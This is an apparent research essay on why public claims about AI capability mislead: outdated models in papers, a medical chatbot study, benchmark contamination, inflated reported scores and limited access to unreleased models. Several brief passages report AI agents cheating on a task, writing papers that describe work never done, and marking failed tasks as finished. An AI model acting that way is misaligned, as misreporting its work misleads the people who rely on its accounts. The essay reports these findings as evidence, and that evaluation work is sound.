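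The most rigorous studies, randomised trials, used the oldest models. In the median trial, the model was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months in the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to researchers' choice of model rather than to slow trials. Their evidence is that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints, and that among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

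That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. A team that chose GPT-3.5 when it was current, and needed two years to recruit patients and publish, would count as having tested a discontinued family, so a slow trial would look like a poor choice of model. The comparison among current families also includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out a remaining effect of slow timelines. They suggest planning trials so that researchers can replace the model when a better one appears, which is sensible either way.

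### Claims about "AI"

Old results would mislead fewer people if papers limited their conclusions to the models they tested, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% interval 47.3–57.9) draw conclusions about AI or language models in general.

DeepSeek V4 Flash gave only about 42% of the abstracts this label. A comparison with human coders showed that it caught about 75% of the abstracts that make such claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If x is the true share, then

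0.75x + 0.05(1 − x) ≈ 0.42, so x ≈ 0.53

Gringras and Salahshoor make a more detailed correction for each paper and get nearly the same result. The practice also seems to be spreading. In the hand-coded sample, the share rose from 42% of papers from 2022–2024 to 60% of those from 2025–2026. Some of these conclusions may be reasonable. A paper that tested ten leading models has better grounds for a general claim than one that tested a single small model, but the audit counts both in the same way.

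### The Australian summarisation trial

A result about one model can become a headline about AI. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports on a trial that Amazon Web Services ran in January and February 2024 for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial regulator. Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Five ASIC employees then compared its summaries with human ones, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The human summaries scored 61 out of 75, and the model's scored 35.

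Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces a news report that says ten ASIC staff wrote the human summaries. The trial covered only five submissions. Amazon tried several models and picked Llama 2 as the most promising, but one part of the task, finding references to ASIC in a long document, was notoriously hard for models of this kind.

The blind comparison is fairly convincing evidence that Llama 2, in this setup, did worse than the staff. But ASIC said the testers had spent only one week optimising the model and its prompts, which had probably hurt its performance. Amazon warned that the results might not apply to other models, and better ones had come out during the trial.

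The findings became public in September 2024, more than six months after the trial ended. The Australian news site Crikey ran the headline "AI worse than humans in every way at summarising information, government trial finds". In *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees*, Landymore wrote on the technology site Futurism that generative AI was "absolutely terrible" at the task compared with humans. Crikey's article named the model and mentioned that a more capable one had replaced it, but people who saw only the headline would have learned neither fact.

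The trial doesn't show whether a better model would have beaten the staff in September 2024. Assuming that one would have is as wrong as applying the result to all AI.

### What better reporting would cost

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for any paper that tests what a model can do. The items include the model's exact version, the date, the access method, the tier and the reason for choosing it, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs. Authors would also have to check that their conclusions match their evidence.

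At a minimum, a paper should state the exact model version, whether its claim concerns the best models or some narrower group, and whether reasoning was on. A journal could reject a paper without review if it omitted any of these that applied. Reporting them would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, such as: "We tested gpt-5.4-mini through OpenAI's API with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to small, inexpensive models and not to the best ones available."

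The minimum should also include the test date, which would add only a few words. Missing dates are the main reason the audit's estimate is so uncertain. A separate specification for VERSIO-AI requires the date and the model version but leaves out the other two items. Gringras and Salahshoor say they haven't yet reconciled the two sets of requirements.

Testing a stronger model costs much more than reporting the details of a weak one. *Frontier Lag* recommends that funders pay for API access, since academics without it may have to keep testing older or free models. The paper doesn't estimate how much this would narrow the gap between published research and the best models.

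A checklist also needs enforcement. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for clinical trials of AI, already calls on authors to state the algorithm's version. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version tested.

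## Do ordinary users get less from a model than it can give?

Researchers who test a model, even an outdated one, start with a fixed set of questions. Someone who turns to a chatbot for help often only half understands their problem, and has to decide what to tell the model and which parts of its reply to act on. The results therefore depend on the user as well as the model, and a model that does well when a researcher gives it the full problem may do much worse when a user has to describe the problem.

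*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without models, models working alone, and human experts, so it can address both whether a model helps people and whether they get everything it could give them. A large medical study made most of the same comparisons.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

A fifth of American chatbot users ask for medical advice, according to a Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by asking 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having certain symptoms. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the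 conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind, which counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also put the scenarios directly to the models:

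| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did no worse at choosing a course of action and clearly better at naming a condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%:

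0.345 / 0.655 × 1.76 ≈ 0.93, and 0.93 / 1.93 ≈ 48%

The 60-point gap between models and users in naming conditions is probably an overestimate. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists more has more chances of a match. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. Models working alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, at least 12 points more than the people who used them. The models still chose wrongly almost half the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with bad advice.

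### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often a model had mentioned a relevant condition. On average it had done so in 68.6% of them, so the success rate fell in two stages:

94.9% (model alone) → 68.6% (mentioned in the conversation) → under 34.5% (in the person's answer)

About 26 points were lost before the model made a correct suggestion. The team read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

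The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

At least 34 more points were lost after the model had made a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted a suggestion because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

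Simulated patients and medical exam questions were both poor substitutes for real people in estimating these losses. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and its results didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard. In several cases, models scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using them gave a correct answer.

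Doctors can also get less from a model than it can give. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Participants in the Oxford study were paid £2.25 and weren't ill. Real patients know their symptoms better and have more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be frightened or in pain. The study was published 16 months after data collection ended in October 2024, and none of the three models it tested was a reasoning model. Newer models might ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores alone would help users much.

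On their project page, Bean and colleagues say more broadly that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The data support that advice for naming conditions with these three models, but people did about equally well with or without a chatbot when deciding what to do.

### Do people improve with experience?

Anthropic has found some evidence that ordinary users get less from a model than it can give. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and was about 4 points when it also adjusted for the model, the country and the type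 of use.

Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, but it can't see whether the advice worked or the client liked the report. As Anthropic acknowledges, early users may also differ from later ones in ways the adjustments miss, and people who gave up on Claude are absent from the data. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 70%. If everyone in the weaker half leaves within six months, the average rises from 65% to 70% without anyone learning anything. Following the same people over time would separate learning from this kind of selection.

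Experienced users were also less likely to hand over a whole task in one instruction and more likely to go back and forth with Claude, which might have brought out some of the kind of information that the Oxford participants left out. Paying users made some effort to choose a suitable model, too. They used Opus, the strongest class of model Anthropic then offered, for 55% of programming tasks and 45% of educational ones. They still used a weaker model for the other 45% of programming tasks, although some of those were probably easy, and people may have been saving their Opus allowance.

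OpenAI reported in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) that a "typical power user", at the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Power users used almost three times as many per message, so they must also have sent well over twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber.

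OpenAI calls the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them a "capability overhang". But its figures compare some users with others, and don't measure what either group could have achieved. Someone who asks for recipes uses few reasoning tokens because recipes don't need many. Data from companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise are better evidence of unused capability. Among employees who use it at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. Some may have had no need for these features, but it seems unlikely that one in eight office workers never has a question that a web search would help answer.

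Both sets of figures come from companies that benefit if customers conclude they should use AI more. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, made the commercial interest explicit in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, writing that the leading AI company will be the one that turns research into products people find useful. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is more sceptical of the idea of a gap. He points out in *How will OpenAI compete?* that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. On that view, the problem may lie in the product rather than in how people use it.

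### When the default product is the right one to test

Evans's point supports a broader objection to much of the criticism of casual testing. If a chatbot tells someone with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room, it doesn't help them that a better description of the symptoms, or a more expensive model, would have produced better advice. The company chose the default model and settings and can change them, while many users don't know there are alternatives. A regulator who wants to know whether a product is safe to sell should therefore test it as people receive it.

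Many economic questions also depend on how people actually use AI. OpenAI argues that more capable models don't raise productivity until people use them in real work. An economist who wants to explain this year's output needs to know what workers did with AI, and a benchmark score from the best available setup could be very misleading.

Few people pay for anything better than the default. New England Public Media (2026) reports that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February, based on Bank of America customers' transactions. That figure excludes employer-provided accounts, but not everyone who uses AI at work has one. In a survey by Ipsos (2026) for Epoch AI, half of people who had used AI for work in the past week had relied only on a personal subscription or on no subscription at all.

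A default test would still understate the danger from determined attackers, who won't settle for typical results. Typical results are also a poor guide to the near future, because companies can move a better model into the free app overnight. Nor can such results show why people do badly. Readers might have concluded that the models knew little medicine if Bean and colleagues had tested only people, or expected patients to do very well if they had tested only the models. Because the study tested both, developers can see that they need to improve the conversation as well as the model's medical judgement.

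### The broadcasters' study of news answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, deliberately tested the default products. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They kept the default settings, so ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from real searches, and the team didn't try to improve the wording because it saw little evidence that ordinary users do. It also argued that people should get accurate news whether or not they pay.

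Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They found at least one significant issue in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant issues with accuracy. The four assistants differed a lot. The last column below comes from the study's raw counts and covers factual accuracy only, because the journalists rated direct quotations separately:

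| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34% instead of 45%. Gemini had by far the most trouble with sources. It also did worst on quotations, with significant errors in about a fifth of the answers that included them, but it had the fewest significant problems with facts.

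Each question in the test began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would type this, and it may have affected the sourcing results. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants off their websites, which probably made the task easier. The raters worked for organisations that want stricter rules for AI companies. Hiding the assistants' names prevented bias against one company but not against AI in general. However, staff at each broadcaster rechecked every issue rated as significant.

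The study supports the conclusion that people who asked free assistants about the news in mid-2025 often got answers with serious flaws, especially in the sources. It doesn't show how well paid models of the time would have done, or whether AI can report news accurately with more reasoning or better instructions. It also didn't compare the assistants with anything else, so readers can't tell whether someone who spent the same two minutes with a search engine would have been better informed.

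The headlines went further. In the headline of its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU put the rate at "45% of the time". Yet the 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing source or too little context, which most readers wouldn't call misrepresentation. The EBU didn't mention in the release that the broadcasters had used free versions. The trade site Journalism.co.uk chose the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The right figure is a fifth if "error" means a significant inaccuracy, and 81% if it includes minor issues of any kind.

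The result was also becoming outdated before it came out. By 16 October 2025, six days before the press release, ChatGPT's free default had changed from GPT-4o to a basic version of GPT-5. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still repeated the 45% figure the following summer. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between its first study, published in February 2025, and this one.

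### Do frequent users judge AI more accurately?

People who use AI more tend to think it can do more. In the survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had a negative opinion of its capabilities, while casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. But only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and proficiency was self-reported, so the sample is weak evidence about the general public.

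Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern among users when it linked a survey of about 9,700 people to their activity on Claude. Those who more often handed over whole tasks said that AI could do a larger share of their work. Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned what AI can do by watching it finish tasks, or may have delegated more because they already believed it was capable. By contrast, people with at least 15 years of work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 points lower than those in their first year, often because they thought it lacked judgement and knowledge of the context. The sample leaned heavily towards programmers and managers and excluded infrequent users.

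These surveys show that frequent users give higher estimates, but not whether the estimates are more accurate. Other surveys offer only indirect clues:

- **Knowledge of how AI works:** Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports that only 39% of respondents knew that AI learns to write from large amounts of text. Frequent users were more likely to know, but someone can understand the training and still misjudge the results.
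- **Checking answers:** In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 34% of daily users always checked AI answers against another source, compared with 15% of all Americans. Daily users may be more aware of mistakes, or may just use AI for work where mistakes cost more.
- **Awareness of mistakes:** In a US survey from May 2025, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70% of people thought AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Knowing that it makes mistakes doesn't tell people which answers are wrong.

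People can also misjudge their own use of AI. In experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when given the task. Participants overestimated how much AI helped with simple tasks. If people misjudge AI's help with tasks this small, their estimates for a whole job are probably unreliable too.

A direct test would ask people to predict which of ten tasks a particular model will complete, then compare their predictions with the model's results. If the model completed five, a light user who predicted three and a heavy user who predicted seven would be equally far off on the total. Someone who predicted five could still have picked the wrong tasks.

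Few surveys seem to separate paying users from free ones, and a simple comparison of their opinions would be hard to interpret. A subscriber who thinks highly of GPT-6 Astra and a free user who is unimpressed by Luna may both be right about the model they used. Researchers would have to ask both groups about the same model to learn whether paying users are better judges of AI.

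## When do tests overstate what AI can do?

People can also overestimate AI, because some tests make models look better than they are. The answers may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have published only the best of several results. Even without these problems, a score can mislead if the test is easier than the work people have in mind.

### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It is hard to avoid when the questions come from public sources, as they do in SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems comes from a public Python project, and the model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. AI developers often train models on the same projects, including the fixes people wrote.

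OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older set of problems and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. For the clearest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models recalled the fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from the problem's ID alone.

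Recall also seems to have raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One problem's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software and guessed that the tests would check for it. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect from published scores.

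The audit also found errors that made models look worse. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected working code because it lacked a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

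The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they include the 31 that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved, it could have gained up to 6.2 points by recalling solutions. The other 51 could have lowered its score by up to 10.2 points if the tests rejected working code it wrote. The score could therefore have been too high or too low, and the audit doesn't show which. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

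### Choosing the best of many scores

A score can be too high even if the questions are new and the grading is perfect. Suppose a developer tries ten setups that are equally good, and measures each with a standard error of 3 points. That is about the error on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond for a model that gets 80% right. Some setups will score above their true level by luck, and the developer publishes the highest score. On average,

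best score = true score + e × standard error

where e is the expected largest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten setups, e is about 1.54, so the published score is about 4.6 points too high.

| Setups tried | e | Average excess in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |

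The effect on comparisons is worse. If the developer compares the best of its ten scores with a single score for an equally good rival, the rival will come out ahead only one time in 11, because each of the 11 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all ten setups answer the same questions, an easy set raises all their scores, and picking the highest score adds less inflation. If half the error variance is shared, the excess for ten setups falls to about 3.3 points. The excess also shrinks if one setup really is much better than the others, because that one would usually score highest without luck.

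Developers can avoid this bias by choosing the best setup on one set of questions and reporting its score on another, as Greenblatt did for GPT-4o on ARC-AGI.

### How developers report scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed within hours of its first appearance on 3 September:

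| Measure | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

For a few hours, these changes made Astra look better against its rivals. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few points of noise and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models fairly. Other changes helped competitors, raising two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test by between one and two points. The pattern looks more like haste than a plan to mislead. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers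 can't work out how much of a change might be noise.

The choice of scaffold made a much bigger difference. ARC Prize found that on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the ARC-AGI series, Astra scored 63% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with an especially powerful one. Both scores are valid, but a reader who sees only the higher score could easily attribute it entirely to the model.

A developer can also publish the score of a model that customers can't get. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had done this with Llama 4, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

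### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. The following April, Epoch AI tested the released o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

OpenAI and Epoch AI tested different models. OpenAI used a prerelease version of o3. ARC Prize, which had also tested a prerelease version, described the public o3 as a different model, tuned for chat and product use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes two other possible explanations from Epoch AI for the lower score. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or more computation, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

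The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45. If the larger set contained all the earlier problems and the released o3 could still solve those 45, it would have scored at least

45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%

The rest of the gap would have to come from the model, the computation or chance. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes without access to the original model and setup.

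OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. He didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores and was fairly sure the public couldn't reproduce them. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini when the model could run Python, while Epoch AI got 11%.

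OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3's record score. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set private. This is not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but a developer who can see the problems can adjust a scaffold to suit them without any training, so readers should have known about the arrangement from the start.

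The 25% score may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI had in its laboratory, but it overstated the ability of the o3 that customers later got.

### Demonstrations

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system that could run the game FreeDoom. Google said the project took a single prompt and cost $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had rerun the task after agents in an earlier attempt appeared to cheat. Google didn't report how many attempts it took, and released neither the prompt nor the code.

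The task may also have been easier than it sounds. Simple operating systems are common student projects, and many are available online, so the agents could have copied one or remembered it from training. Google mentioned this possibility but didn't report checking for it. Rabanser and colleagues still saw the project as further evidence that agents can work for a long time with little or no help. That seems reasonable, though a single run with so much missing can't show how often they succeed.

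A successful test is stronger evidence than a failed one only if readers know which parts of the work people did. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that testers document every intervention, release the logs and report the cost. In the paper's first experiment, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it on the App Store. It needed human help once, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. Because the researchers reported that help, readers can judge how much it matters.

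Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can also select its best results by submitting many AI-written papers to peer-reviewed conferences and announcing only the acceptances. With enough submissions, even a system whose papers are usually rejected is likely to get one accepted.

### Why high scores may not carry over to work

Code changes that pass a benchmark's tests can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their strictness. They rejected some for failing to fix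 the bug or for breaking other code, and others for poor style.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually adopted, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Some of the benchmark's tests were therefore too lenient, though OpenAI found that others were too strict.

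The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Newer models also did poorly on a test that resembles a job more closely. In each of SWE-CoWork's 101 programming tasks, an agent has to get the details from simulated colleagues, write the code and report on its work. According to *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), a Russian news report, GPT-6 Astra completed eight tasks (7.92%) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven. The best agents obtained only 64% of the requirements from their colleagues.

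Giving agents all the requirements at the start didn't raise the share of completed tasks, so poor communication wasn't the only obstacle. A different scaffold or a larger budget might change the result, so the report goes too far in concluding that the agents can't do the work. But 31% of the tasks that agents marked as finished failed the tests, so an employer who relied on the agents' own accounts would overestimate them.

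### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if its result is easy to check, such as by running a program or comparing a number with the right answer. Benchmarks need such checks to grade thousands of answers cheaply. They therefore tend to test the kinds of work on which AI has improved fastest, and people who generalize from benchmark scores to all work will expect too much of AI.

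Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

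A lack of computation doesn't seem to have been the problem, since both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI review their drafts dozens of times, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues didn't vary the budget, so they can't rule out that more computation would help, though extra reasoning usually didn't improve results in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

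Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), came to a similar conclusion. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and scientists at US national laboratories had set conditions for each follow-up. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Meeting every condition is a high standard, but honest reporting is a basic requirement. Someone who only skimmed these papers could easily have thought that the agents had done real research.

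An AI agent's success at a task probably depends on the task's difficulty and familiarity, as well as on whether it is verifiable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models, even though code is usually easier to check than research.

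### "You prompted it wrong"

Supporters of AI often blame the prompt for poor results. The objection is fair when they name a change and show the new result. Glazunov and Brand did this with Meta's security test, so anyone could see what they had changed and argue about whether it was reasonable.

If the objection doesn't name a specific change to the test, it only asserts that some better setup exists. No number of failures can refute that, because there is always another prompt to try. The claim that AI can't do a task is similarly hard to prove, because nobody can test every setup. But a single well-documented success would show that AI can do the task, so the person who believes a better setup exists is in the best position to resolve the dispute.

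Failed attempts still count as evidence if they were serious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a working setup exists, and that each serious attempt would find it 30% of the time. After five independent attempts have failed, the chance that it exists is

(0.5 × 0.7⁵) / (0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 14%

If a model is thought to have a 50% chance of having a capability, and a casual prompt would reveal that capability only 5% of the time, one failed prompt lowers the estimate only to 49%. "You prompted it wrong" is therefore a good reply to a screenshot of a failure in a free chat app, but it is much weaker after several teams have tried different scaffolds and failed.

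Kirgis and colleagues tested the objection by repeating one of their two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. One repetition doesn't rule out a better setup, but critics should now say what else they would change. Newer models have since overtaken both of those tested, and a success by one of them wouldn't count as a reversal of these results.

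People who defend AI by demanding the prompt behind every failure should examine successes just as closely, including how many attempts came before them. OpenAI's higher score for o3, for example, depended on a setup that outsiders couldn't see or repeat.

### Do public estimates err low on balance?

FrontierMath shows how hard it is to work out the net effect of errors in opposite directions. OpenAI's 25% score overstated the released o3's ability, but errors in the benchmark were lowering models' scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Errors had affected 42% of the problems. Scores were "higher across the board" after the corrections, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), although the models' ranking changed little.

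Those errors may also have distorted an earlier estimate of what models could do. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled over 100 runs by various models, which together had solved 57% of the problems, and predicted that further runs would probably not take the total above 70%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the corrected version. Most of that improvement may have come from a better model, but faulty problems could also have lowered the earlier ceiling, because more attempts don't help when the answer key is wrong.

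Whether a claim overstates or understates what AI can do depends on who makes it and what it is about. Tests of free apps and papers that use old models tend to underestimate the best models. Company announcements tend to overstate what customers will get, and benchmarks can overstate how much useful work a model will do. The same person could make both mistakes, by dismissing AI after a bad answer from Luna and then buying a product because of a score that Astra got with a special scaffold.

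The evidence so far shows that public claims can greatly overestimate or underestimate AI, but not which error is more common. Famous reversals can't show this either, because people rarely publish retests that confirm a failure. In a better study, researchers would draw a random sample of public claims about AI from newspapers, research papers and company announcements. They would decide in advance whether each claim concerned a model's best, typical or reliable performance, then retest that model with a fixed budget. If 200 claims turned out to be wrong and 60% of those were too low, the researchers could conclude that errors in that sample tended to be underestimates.

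## What can outside testers reach, and what access would they need?

Researchers who retest a sample of public claims need access to the models the claims are about, and often they can't get it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 in June. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. AI companies also have stronger models that only their own staff use. Even a model that anyone can buy may be impossible to test on some subjects, because its safeguards block the questions.

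### What unreleased models change

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unusual view of unreleased models by letting it study internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company's models have been improving. It relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the public never received. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that these models are dated by the day most employees could first use them, instead of by a release date.

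In METR's main analysis, index scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its newest internal models. That difference is small compared with the interval.

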